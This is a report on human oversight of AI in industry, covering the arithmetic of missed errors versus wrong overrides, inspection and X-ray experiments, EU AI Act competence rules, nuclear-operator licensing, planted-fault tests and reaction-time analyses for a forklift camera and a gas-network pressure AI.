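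Oversight reduces the number of errors only if the errors the overseer catches (*ed*) outnumber the correct outputs they wrongly override ((1 − *e*)*f*). As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to override, so oversight helps only if the overseer makes fewer wrong overrides. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a psychology article, accordingly treats the case where the AI is right and the human disagrees as more pressing. The table shows the limits on wrong overrides for an overseer who catches 60% of errors.

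| AI's error rate | Highest share of correct outputs the overseer can wrongly override before oversight adds errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7%, or 1 in 15 |
| 2% | 1.2%, or 1 in 82 |
| 0.5% | 0.3%, or 1 in 332 |
| 0.1% | 0.06%, or 1 in 1,665 |

In practice, *d* and *f* tend to rise and fall together. A person who trusts the AI more will override it less, both when it is wrong and when it is right. Telling staff to be more sceptical will probably raise both figures, and if the AI is very accurate, the extra overrides of right outputs can easily outnumber the extra errors caught. To raise *d* without raising *f*, the overseer needs something that helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

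The inspection experiments fit this fairly well. The next table compares how often the AI alone was wrong with how often the decision was wrong after a person had the final say. The figures for the AI alone, and all those for circuit boards and X-rays, were calculated from detection and override rates in the two papers. The X-ray data come from a second experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions.

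| Task | AI alone | Person sees the AI's score or verdict | Person also sees a highlighted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards, Senoner and colleagues | 2.5% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| Chocolate, mixed faults, Müller and colleagues | 20% | 14.3% | 8.7% |
| Chocolate, faults that are hard to see, Müller and colleagues | 20% | 24.3% | 12.5% |
| Chest X-rays, Senoner and colleagues | 10% | 29% | 21% |

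When shown only a score or verdict, people did worse than the AI alone in three of the four tasks. The exception was the chocolate with mixed faults, many of which were easy to see. Highlights improved the result every time, even in the chocolate experiments, where some were misplaced. But *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. A highlighted spot on a circuit board is probably more useful than a plausible written explanation because the worker can check the spot on the board. For the gas AI, the nearest equivalent would be showing the measured pressure beside the predicted one.

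### When some errors cost more than others

The formula counts every error equally, but errors in industry rarely cost the same. If a missed error costs *C* and a wrong override costs *K*, oversight is worthwhile when *edC* is greater than (1 − *e*)*fK*, before counting the overseer's wages. In the earlier example with 2% wrong overrides, oversight added errors overall, but it would still be worthwhile if a missed error cost more than about 1.6 times as much as a wrong override.

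The X-ray experiment is an extreme case. The AI alone missed two of the seven lesions, while the radiologists missed fewer than one on average. However, the radiologists in the heatmap group also raised about seven extra false alarms per 50 images, so by the simple count they made things much worse. The extra false alarms are worthwhile if missing a lesion is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, and most patients would presumably say it is.

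Case B has a similar imbalance. An operator who wrongly distrusts the AI and returns a district to its winter settings lets some gas leak, but one who wrongly trusts it may leave homes without heating. A gas company should therefore tolerate quite a lot of unnecessary overrides. In a chemical plant the two mistakes may be closer in severity, because an unnecessary shutdown is expensive and can be dangerous. The direction of the override also matters. Workers at Siemens overrode the AI in both directions, rejecting good boards, which wasted them, and approving flagged ones, which sent defects to customers.

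The formula also assumes that an overseer who spots an error corrects it. This is true of a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. But an operator who correctly distrusts the AI's pressure setting can still choose a worse one, which is another reason to have a conservative setting ready.

An employer can't take its own values of *d* and *f* from a study of chocolate bars, and it may struggle to measure *d* in normal work. An AI that errs once in a thousand outputs will make only about ten errors in ten thousand, and the company won't know about the ones everybody missed. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. A company that planted known errors could estimate how many its own overseers catch, although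 people who know that a drill is under way may be unusually alert.

### Ben Green's objection

A legal duty of oversight could do more harm than having none if people oversee AI this unevenly. Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 policies. He claims that people can't perform the oversight functions that the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. A public body can point to the official who reviews each case to justify adopting an algorithm that it could not defend on its own merits. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the public body can both blame that official.

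Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan before the algorithm could be used.

Green's argument concerns government decisions, such as those based on risk scores in criminal justice, and does not fully apply to industry. A refinery has automatic trips that work whatever the operator believes. A gas operator also eventually finds out whether the pressure was too low, whereas a judge who detains someone because of a risk score never learns what that person would have done if released. Green's point about legitimacy applies more easily, because a provider that calls a bad output harmless because an operator will catch it is using the operator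 to justify a faulty system.

The AI Act offers a partial answer, because Article 14 treats human oversight as a last layer of protection and not as an excuse for a poor model. But the Act sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch faults, so it does not require the kind of evidence Green wants.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's analysis

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, agrees with much of Green's diagnosis. Its September 2025 analysis lists twelve flawed assumptions about human oversight, including that oversight can make up for a system's defects. The EDPS argues that flawed algorithms often produce subtle errors that even well-trained people overlook, and that relying on reviewers can discourage organisations from testing the system properly.

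Another assumption is that a system will hand over control when it meets a situation it can't handle. It may not detect such a situation, and even if it does, it may have no mechanism for deferring to a person. EDPS also doubts that explanations help much in unusual situations, which is when oversight matters most. It cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which simple explanations of wrong recommendations made treatment choices less accurate. The Siemens result suggests explanations can help, but it concerned visible defects of familiar kinds, so the two findings don't really conflict.

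The EDPS analysis illustrates each assumption with a real case. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme. US investigators criticised the driver but found that Uber's system did too little to ensure the driver was paying attention. In Poland, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. The EDPS also cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more inclined to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones. Employees tended to put the company's interests first, which suggests that an overseer under production pressure may do the same.

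Unlike Green, who wants to replace human oversight, the EDPS wants to improve it. It recommends giving overseers enough time for review, decent working conditions and freedom from reprisals, and treats oversight as one safeguard among several. Its most far-reaching suggestion is that when people rely heavily on a system that only gives advice, the organisation using it should presume that the system is acting autonomously and apply effective oversight accordingly.

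That would be a considerable change for the advisory version of Case B, which probably falls outside Article 14. Under EDPS's approach, a gas company whose operators accept nearly every recommendation should treat the AI as if it set the pressures itself. EDPS says it is not interpreting the law, so this is good practice and not an obligation. Any control room can easily apply it by counting how often its operators disagree with the AI. If they rarely disagree, the AI may simply be good, but the company can't assume that anybody is checking the recommendations.

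### Can better design rescue oversight?

Defenders of human oversight mostly accept the evidence against it. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that overseers miss errors, introduce new ones, and are sometimes given tasks no human could do. They argue that the technology, the job and the organisation should be designed together, and the result judged by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. Assigning an overseer does not show that this standard has been met. Their most ambitious goal is synergy, where the person and the AI together outperform either alone.

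Recommendations differ on where to start improving oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* concentrates on the user interface and on work design, which it calls overlooked. It favours keeping the automation and improving the overseer's position over handing tasks back to people. *Human-in-the-Loop*, a paper on non-destructive testing (checking parts such as welds without damaging them), recommends training, explainable systems, suitable metrics and a deliberate division of tasks between people and machines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as an organisational design problem first and an interface problem second. The Polish case supports that order, because a better screen would not have helped advisers whose managers had banned overrides.

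The Siemens experiment is the strongest evidence that design can improve oversight. Both groups had the same AI, boards and time limit, but overseers who saw one extra image removed errors, while those who didn't see it added them. This refutes the broad claim that people can't oversee AI. But the task suited people unusually well, because they had a good board on screen for comparison and the faults were visible in the picture. These experiments haven't shown that design can keep a person alert to a fault that appears once a winter.

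Software can do some of that checking. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, the system showed the exact setting from its learned model only if it fell within a range calculated by a second model, built from expert knowledge. Otherwise the operator saw only the procedure and the range. A similar check on the gas AI could reject an implausibly low pressure at three in the morning without relying on anyone's attention. The operator would still have to catch the plausible mistakes, which are the hardest to spot.

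Green and the designers both want evidence that a particular person can catch particular faults in a particular job, but they disagree about what should happen until that evidence exists. Green would keep the system out of use, whereas Article 14 lets a provider sell it with a reasoned case that oversight will work. For the forklift in Case A, waiting for better evidence would be hard to justify, because no interface can give the driver more than a few seconds, and the warehouse can already separate people from trucks. For the gas network, before connecting the AI to the governors, the company could run it in advisory mode for a winter, plant some bad schedules among the good ones, and count how many of the bad ones its operators reject.

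## What competence does the overseer need, and how can it be tested?

An overseer needs to know the process, know where this particular AI fails, be able to run the process without the AI, and judge when to rely on it. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the "necessary competence" but sets no exam or retesting interval. The strictest existing model is the licensing of nuclear control-room operators, and much of it would suit Case B, the gas network.

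### Four parts of competence

The gas operator first has to understand the network, including which districts run short soonest on a cold evening, how long the gas already in the pipes will last, and which governor feeds which streets. An operator who doesn't know this can't tell when a pressure is wrong. Only the employer can teach it, because the provider sells the same software to companies with different networks.

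The overseer also needs to know where the AI fails, and even an operator with thirty years' experience may know nothing about that. Most of this knowledge, such as how the AI performs in a severe frost, has to come from the provider's instructions. But the provider won't know, for example, that a new housing estate is missing from the historical data, so the employer should keep its own record of the AI's local mistakes and train overseers on it.

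To take over by hand, the overseer has to stop the AI, return the governors to their winter settings, and then adjust each district as demand rises. The provider can explain how to stop the AI, but the employer has to give the overseer practice at taking over.

Judgement is the hardest part to teach. Knowing the AI's limits does not by itself prevent automation bias, and an operator can also distrust the AI so much that the company gets no benefit from it. People probably learn to judge a system by seeing many right and wrong outputs and finding out afterwards which were which. A reliable AI produces few wrong outputs, so someone has to add them to the training deliberately.

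A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends that the provider build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and that the employer use it to train and test overseers. In the guide's example of an insulin pump, the system proposes an inappropriate dose. To pass, the doctor must spot the error, mark it as wrong and enter the correct dose.

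| Part of competence | From the provider | From the employer |
|---|---|---|
| The process | Little, beyond what the AI assumes about the network | Nearly all of it |
| Where this AI fails | Known limits, test results, changes in each version | A record of local mistakes |
| Taking over by hand | How to stop the AI and hold a manual setting | Procedures, practice and a simulator |
| When to rely on the AI | A forced-error mode and examples of faults | Realistic cases, feedback and time to train |

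Providers may soon have to specify more clearly what competence the overseers of their systems need. According to VDE, the planned European standard on human oversight will cover competency requirements for the employer's overseers as part of the instructions for use.

### AI literacy and necessary competence

The AI Act has two rules on what staff must know, and the July 2026 amendments weakened only one of them. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The amended version requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account people's experience and training and the context in which they use the AI. Employers need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. The recitals justify the change by citing the burden of compliance, particularly for smaller companies.

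Article 4 applies beyond high-risk systems, so it also covers the advisory version of Case B. A gas company could probably comply by offering its operators a sensible course. The Commission must publish practical examples, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the Member States, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

Article 26(2) is stricter than Article 4 because it concerns the person the employer appoints. Suppose two operators attend the same half-day course and one understands none of it. The employer has probably met Article 4 for both, but it can't lawfully assign the operator who understood nothing to oversee a high-risk AI system until that person has learned more. A certificate of attendance is therefore evidence of a measure under Article 4 but only weak evidence of competence under Article 26.

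The new Article 4 probably doesn't lower the standard for overseers as well, because its sentence about guarantees refers only to "this obligation". Recital 91 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also says that overseers should have the necessary competence, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. An employer may therefore have to ensure that its overseers reach a given level of AI literacy, even though it doesn't have to do so for the rest of its staff.

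### How skills fade

An operator who was competent when appointed may not remain competent, because an AI that sets the pressures takes away the daily practice of setting them. Measurements from working plants are scarce, and the nearest industrial evidence comes from simulators. In a 2014 study, Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank trained people to start up a simulated waste-water plant and tested them again after a break. Refresher sessions during the break helped people keep the skill.

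Some skills seem to fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues, also in 2014, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away some of the automation. The pilots still scanned the instruments and handled the controls fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. A gas operator may likewise remember how to enter a pressure long after losing the ability to judge what it should be. A test of manual running should therefore require the operator to choose the settings as well as enter them.

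The best-known measurement involving AI comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

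The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused part of the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres also carried out more examinations in the second period, 1,382 including those done with AI, up from 795, and busier doctors may find less. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose an ability. They may instead have got used to searching less carefully, which would be easier to reverse.

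Even so, the finding is worrying for Case B. The doctors still did almost half of their examinations without the AI, whereas a gas operator might go a whole winter without setting a pressure.

### Licensed nuclear operators

In the United States, anyone who operates the controls of a nuclear power reactor needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* limits each licence to one facility and to the controls it specifies. A licence lasts at most six years and ends if the operator leaves the company. A licence for one plant therefore does not prove competence at another, and the same principle is sensible for overseeing AI systems.

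To stay active, operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under the direction of a licensed operator, including a full tour of the plant, before they return. Operators also need a medical examination every two years.

Nuclear plant operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each requalification programme, which may last no longer than 24 months. The standard programme also lists events that operators must practise, on the plant or in a simulator. For example, they must practise controlling the feedwater or steam generators by hand every year, and dealing with a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction every two years. Plants may replace this list with an approved programme based on an analysis of the job.

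For a nuclear plant operator's first licence, the examinations and their evaluation must follow the criteria of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 55.40 Implementation*. After that, the company that runs the plant writes and marks the tests, and the NRC checks its work. NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024) calls for at least two inspectors to review a written examination, ten single-task tests and four simulator scenarios every two years, and to watch operators take an operating test. The inspectors also check whether the company's examiners noticed the operators' mistakes. If the NRC loses confidence in those examiners, it can run the examination itself.

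The inspectors also look at exam security. Companies test their crews over several weeks, so they need different versions of the test, and the inspectors check that questions and scenarios don't repeat too often. Any employer that plants AI faults will face the same problem, since operators will probably tell the next shift what came up.

An operator who fails needs remedial training and a new examination. For advanced reactors, *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program* of the Code of Federal Regulations expressly removes operators from licensed duties until they pass a retake. If more than 20% of a plant's operators or crews fail, the NRC records a performance deficiency, and at 50% it may inspect the whole training programme.

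The NRC plans to loosen these rules. Its *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists the regulation on operators' licences among those under revision. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul that would make licensing control-room staff more flexible. The advanced-reactor rules already replace the fixed number of shifts with a proficiency programme that each company designs and the NRC approves.

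The nuclear scheme has three gaps when applied to AI. First, operators practise failures of automatic controls, and trainers can list most of these failures because conventional controls follow rules that engineers can write down. A learned model can produce a plausible wrong setting that nobody thought to list. Second, the scheme does not separately measure how often operators override a system that was right. Third, examinations follow a fixed schedule. Operators must know about design changes, but a software update does not in itself require a new examination.

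Copying the whole scheme would also be too expensive for most employers. Gas networks and factories have no equivalent of the NRC to check their examiners, and many have no simulator.

### Competence management in process plants

In process plants, employers mostly assess competence themselves. In 2007, the UK's Health and Safety Executive and two professional bodies for engineering and computing published guidance on managing competence for safety-related systems. Under this guidance, the employer defines what each role requires, assesses people against those criteria, monitors them at work and audits the process. It must also check that the assessors are competent. If someone falls short, the employer must act, for example by retraining or supervising them. The employer decides how often to repeat the assessments.

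IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic trips and similar safety systems in process plants, also requires companies to have a procedure for managing the competence of everyone involved with these systems. The procedure must include periodic assessments and a new assessment when somebody changes role. Operators must learn what the trip does, at what point it acts and what danger it prevents.

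This approach is easier to adapt to AI than nuclear licensing is, because an employer can add "knows where the gas AI fails" to the criteria for a role. But an employer that writes its own criteria can set them too low. IEC 61511 applies to the trip, while an optimising AI normally runs in the separate control system, so a company could comply without testing whether anyone can oversee the AI.

### Qualified persons in Germany

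German law distinguishes between people who use work equipment and people who inspect it. Under the industrial safety ordinance (*Betriebssicherheitsverordnung*), employers must instruct users before they first use the equipment and at least once a year after that, and must keep a record. Only a "qualified person" with relevant vocational training, professional experience and recent work in the field may carry out inspections. Qualified persons are not subject to the employer's technical instructions when they inspect equipment, and the employer may not disadvantage them for this work.

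An additional rule from the statutory accident insurers applies to the forklift driver in Case A. Drivers must be at least 18, suitable for the work and trained, and must have demonstrated their ability. The employer must also assign them in writing. Training normally ends with a theory test and a driving test, and a person who fails can't be assigned to drive. Drivers who pass receive the annual instruction but don't have to retake the tests.

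For AI, annual instruction is weak evidence of competence because it proves only that somebody explained the camera. It may also be out of date within a month if the manufacturer updates the software. German employers must give new instruction when they introduce new equipment or technology, but whether a software update counts is debatable. The qualified person would be a good model for someone who reviews an AI periodically and needs independence from production, but not for the operator who monitors it overnight.

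| Scheme | Who assesses | How and how often | After a failure | What it lacks for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear operators | The NRC's criteria for the first licence; then the plant's company, under NRC inspection | Operating test every year; written examination in each programme of up to 24 months | Retraining and a new examination | A measure of wrong overrides; retesting after updates |
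| UK guidance and IEC 61511 | The employer | Assessment against criteria for the role, at intervals the employer sets | The employer retrains, supervises or reassigns | Criteria for overseeing AI; an outside check |
| German forklift drivers | The trainer, then the employer | Theory and driving tests once; instruction every year | No assignment as a driver | Any later test; a clear rule on updates |

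### Designing a test for Case B

A gas company could combine the nuclear tests with AESIA's forced errors. The operator would work in a simulated control room where the AI issues pressure schedules, some of them wrong. The simulator should run the same version of the AI as the real network. The Code of Federal Regulations similarly requires that simulators for advanced reactors normally reflect the most recent fuel load.

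If the provider trained its AI in a simulator, as Yokogawa did for the Fadhili gas plant, it may be able to lend the company a version of that simulator. But if the simulator models severe frost badly, operators who use it will learn the same errors as the AI, so engineers should compare the pressures it predicts with those recorded on real cold nights.

The planted faults should vary. One schedule could rely on a temperature sensor that stopped updating at noon, another on a forecast of mild weather for an evening that turns icy, and another on a pipe that a repair crew has closed. Some of the faulty schedules should look almost right. A fault counts as caught only if the operator acts in time and chooses a safe pressure.

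The number of faults in the test affects how well it separates good overseers from poor ones. Suppose a good overseer catches 90% of faults, a poor one catches 60%, and the pass mark is 80%. The table shows how often each would pass if all faults are equally hard to catch and the results are independent.

| Overseer | Passes by catching 4 of 5 faults | Passes by catching 16 of 20 faults |
|---|---|---|
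| Catches 90% of faults | 92% | 96% |
| Catches 60% of faults | 34% | 5% |

A third of the poor overseers would pass a test with five faults, so the company needs about twenty faults. It can mix them with 60 correct schedules. If the AI issues a schedule every 15 minutes, 80 schedules take 20 hours, which the company could split into four sessions before winter. One session should contain no faults, so that operators don't learn to expect them. Speeding up the simulator would save money but also remove the boredom, and the test should include its effect on operators.

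The operator also needs a limit on wrong overrides, or somebody who rejected every schedule would get full marks. The limit depends on costs. Assume that the AI is wrong once in 200 schedules, that the operator catches 80% of its errors, and that leaving homes without heating costs 50 times as much as an unnecessary return to the winter settings. Oversight is then worthwhile as long as the operator wrongly overrides less than

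(0.005 × 0.8 × 50) ÷ 0.995 ≈ 20%

of the correct schedules. But operators will probably catch fewer faults in real work, where faults are much rarer than in the test. If they caught only 40%, the limit would fall to about 10%. It is safer to use the lower figure, which allows six wrong overrides in 60 correct schedules. An operator who wrongly overrides 5% of correct schedules would pass this part about 97% of the time, and one who overrides 20% about 3% of the time.

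Some faults deserve more weight than others. In its initial licence examinations, the NRC deducts three points for one critical error in the simulator and fails any applicant who makes more than one. The gas company could likewise fail an operator who misses two faults that would have cut off customers, even if they catch the other eighteen.

The operator's ability to run the network by hand needs its own test. In the simulator, the operator could run a district through an icy evening with the AI off, choosing the pressures from temperature and demand. To keep up the skill between tests, each operator could also run one real district by hand for a shift every month in mild weather, though this would leak a little more gas. Nobody should practise on the live network during a frost.

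AESIA would keep forced errors out of live systems because they could cause real ones. A company could run a more realistic test by planting bad schedules during a winter in advisory mode, but it would need to block any that the overseer accepts from reaching the governors.

### Marking, failing and retesting

The company's trainers can run the test, but the operator's shift manager should not mark it, because a manager who is short of staff has a reason to pass everyone. The provider should supply examples of known faults but should not mark the test either, because good results make its product look easy to oversee. An engineer from another gas company could check a sample of the marking, which would partly substitute for the NRC's inspectors.

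An operator who fails should stop overseeing the AI until they have retrained and passed a new test with different faults, but can keep doing other work. Even an operator who catches 90% of faults and wrongly overrides only 5% of correct schedules would fail at least one part of the test about 7% of the time by chance, so a single failure shouldn't count heavily against anyone. If more than a fifth of the operators fail, the company should look first at the training and the screens. If nearly all of them miss the same fault, the company should tell the provider, because retraining is unlikely to help operators notice a fault that competent people can't see.

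Each model update can make part of the operator's knowledge out of date. Suppose operators have learned that the AI underestimates demand in a frost, so they raise its pressures. If a new version corrects the error, operators who keep raising the pressures will be overriding a system that is right. A retest should include cases that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right, as well as any new weaknesses the provider has found. AESIA also advises paying special attention to training when a new version arrives.

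A full 20-hour test after every update would be impractical. A session of an hour or two could check whether operators have understood the change, though it would be too short to measure how many faults they catch. The company could also ask the provider to hold back all but urgent updates between November and March, so that operators use the version they trained on throughout the winter.

No study has yet shown that people who pass such a test will catch a real fault after a few uneventful years on the job. The company can start to find out by comparing operators' test scores with their responses to unannounced drills. Until then, a pass is good evidence that an operator can oversee the AI when alert, but weaker evidence that they will be alert during a night shift.

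## How can oversight be arranged on a factory floor and in a control room?

The right arrangement depends mainly on how quickly a fault causes harm. If a person has time to notice the fault, understand it and act, the company must keep other alarms from using up that time. If nobody can react in time, as with a forklift about to hit someone, the overseer has to set safe limits beforehand and, after a fault, find out what went wrong and take the truck out of use if necessary. In both cases, an automatic safeguard that does not depend on the same sensor as the AI should cover the errors people miss.

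### Standards and official guidance

The planned European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, also deals with reaction time early on. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Following the standard gives no presumption of conformity with Article 14 until the EU cites a final version in the Official Journal.

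In the table of contents from DIN, the part on risk management starts with risk scenarios and the reaction timeframe, then covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and overload. Three categories of oversight measure follow: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Later headings cover four functions for the overseer, who may need to disregard, override or reverse an output, or bring the system to a safe state. The headings don't show how fast an overseer must react or when a later review is enough, but they suggest useful questions to ask about any system.

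The draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so a gas company that only buys its AI will probably encounter the standard through the provider's instructions. BSI, the British standards body, adds on its page *AI trustworthiness framework* that the draft is not specific to any sector, and forklift makers may also use it until machinery has its own standards.

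An international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, offers only guidance on the same subject. It was open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The European draft also contains requirements, so an auditor can check a product against it. A company could still use the international draft to organise its own control room.

AESIA, the Spanish agency that proposed forced-error tests, generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect, even if the system takes many actions. It is reluctant to rely on someone who can only reverse actions afterwards, because some harm is hard to undo. Whichever arrangement a company chooses, AESIA wants a way to deactivate the system immediately and a plan for continuing the work without it. The system should also record what it proposed and what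 the person finally did.

This advice suits AESIA's own examples, an insulin pump and a system for granting aid, because a doctor or official has time to consider each case. It suits industry less well. Nobody can approve an emergency brake, and a gas AI that recalculated the pressures in ten districts every 15 minutes would need an approval every 90 seconds. A gas company could instead approve a range of pressures for each district once a day and let the AI adjust them within it. The operator would then have to consider only the proposals outside the range. (Companies that follow the Spanish guide should also note that it refers to an older Part 1 of the European draft, which covered logging, transparency and oversight. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now gives Part 1 the title "Logging" alone.)

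The official guidance closest to industrial practice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a voluntary document that nine agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK issued on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, so they want mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual control, and thresholds for when this happens.

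### Case A: too fast for an overseer

Suppose a forklift is travelling at 3 m/s, just under 11 km/h, when a worker steps out from behind boxes 4 metres ahead. (All figures for Cases A and B are illustrative.) The camera fails to recognise the worker. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 4.5 metres before braking starts, so the forklift hits the worker without slowing. A remote overseer needs the same time to react and also has to wait for the video to arrive.

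The stopping distance is the distance covered during the delay plus the braking distance:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The table assumes that the truck slows by 2 m/s every second.

| Who or what brakes | Delay | Stopping distance at 3 m/s | Stopping distance at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic brake | 0.3 seconds | 3.2 m | 1.0 m |
| Driver | 1.5 seconds | 6.8 m | 2.8 m |
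| Remote overseer | 2 seconds | 8.3 m | 3.6 m |

At 3 m/s, only the automatic brake can stop the truck within 4 metres. At half that speed, the driver can too. In theory, so can the remote overseer, but only if they are watching that truck at the time, and with twenty trucks on the screen they usually won't be.

The most useful decision in this case therefore comes before the shift starts. A safety officer can set a lower speed near blind corners, move the stacks back from the aisle, or close the aisle to pedestrians while trucks are using it. The speed limit works even if the camera fails to recognise a person, as long as the truck enforces it automatically. It also makes every trip take longer, so the person who sets it should not be responsible for the day's output.

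Automatic protection is the next layer, but a brake that relies on the camera to recognise a person will not engage when the camera misses one. A second device, such as a laser scanner that reacts to any obstacle in the truck's path, would not depend on that recognition. It would also brake for stray pallets, and annoyed drivers might press to have it switched off. The warehouse can reduce these stops by keeping the aisles clear.

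Near misses are hard to review because the camera's event log contains only the people the camera detected, and the dangerous events are the ones it missed. Reviewers could look for hard braking by a driver when the camera gave no warning, ask drivers to report such moments, and check a sample of the video. If they find no misses in 300 randomly chosen encounters between trucks and pedestrians, the camera could still be missing up to about 1% of people, at 95% confidence. In a warehouse with 500 encounters a day, that would mean up to about five missed people a day, so a sample with no misses is reassuring only if it is large.

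The safety officer must also be able to withdraw the truck, and any others running the same software, without waiting for the manufacturer to explain the fault. The trucks might stay in use at walking pace, as if they had no camera.

The four functions in the draft standard work quite differently on a forklift. The driver can disregard a false warning. The driver may occasionally need to override the automatic slowing, but the override should expire after a few seconds, or drivers will leave it on. Nobody can reverse a collision. The safe state is normally a standstill, but a truck that brakes sharply with its load raised may tip over or drop the load, so the truck should already be moving slowly whenever its forks are up.

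### Case B: twenty minutes to act

The gas operator usually has hours to correct a mistake, but some faults would develop faster. Suppose the AI lowers the pressure in a district just as demand peaks on a cold evening, and homes start to lose gas after 20 minutes.

| Step | Minutes | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | 5 | 5 |
| Work out the cause | 6 | 11 |
| Change the setting | 2 | 13 |
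| Wait for the network to respond | 4 | 17 |

The operator succeeds with three minutes to spare. If two other alarms arrive first and each takes two minutes, the total rises to 21 minutes and the response comes too late. Four such alarms would raise the total to 25 minutes.

The 17 minutes are also an average. If the actual time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of three minutes, the operator will be late about one time in six, even without other alarms. An employer that tests its operators should therefore look at the slowest responses as well as the typical ones.

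Diagnosis is the easiest step to shorten. An operator who sees the pressure falling can return the district to its conservative winter settings before finding out whether the cause is a bad forecast, a broken sensor or a software error. This cuts the response to 11 minutes. With the four extra alarms, it would take 19, which is just in time. This works only if the winter settings are safe whatever the cause. Raising the pressure could be dangerous if a repair crew has opened a pipe, for instance, so the screen has to show where crews are working.

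The company can also calculate a deadline. The operator takes two minutes to change the setting and the network takes four to respond, so the operator has to begin by minute 14. If nobody has acted by then, a simple timer outside the AI could automatically return the governors to their winter settings, and the pressure would recover by about minute 18. Because nobody would know yet when the fault began, the timer would have to start from a measured drop in pressure. It would start somewhat late, so the company should shorten the countdown to compensate.

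Alert-triggered intervention works best as the main form of oversight here. Continuous monitoring makes sense for a few hours on the coldest evenings, perhaps with a second operator, but not as a permanent task, because people's attention fades when little happens. After each cold night, an engineer can check whether the AI's forecast error is growing.

Reversing an output is of limited use in this case. The operator can restore the previous setting in seconds, but the network takes four minutes to respond because the pipes have to refill with the gas that customers have already drawn.

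### Alarm overload and Milford Haven

EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, sets benchmarks for how many alarms an operator can handle. In steady operation, less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes is manageable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. After a major upset, fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes should be manageable, while more than 100 is definitely excessive.

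These figures measure an operator's workload, so meeting them doesn't guarantee that the operator will respond to a particular fault in time. Four extra alarms in 20 minutes, or one every five minutes, count as manageable, but they make the gas operator late. The control room should therefore sort alarms by how soon the operator has to act as well as by when they arrived. If the gas alarm goes to the top of the list, the other four can wait and the response still takes 17 minutes.

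AI can add to the load on operators. CISA warns that false alarms from AI distract them and may lead to further human error, and advises companies to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of true ones. Suppose an AI checks 200 governors every hour and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of its checks. It will produce two false alerts an hour, or 1,440 in 30 days. If one real fault occurs in that time, an operator who dismisses every alert will be right more than 99.9% of the time. Before switching on such a tool, the company should set a limit on false alerts per shift and require the provider to meet it.

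The explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales on 24 July 1994 is the classic example of alarm overload, though it did not involve AI. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant about five hours earlier, and the operators kept trying to stabilise it. In the last 11 minutes they faced 275 alarms, or 25 a minute, according to the full investigation report. Spending two minutes on each would have taken more than nine hours.

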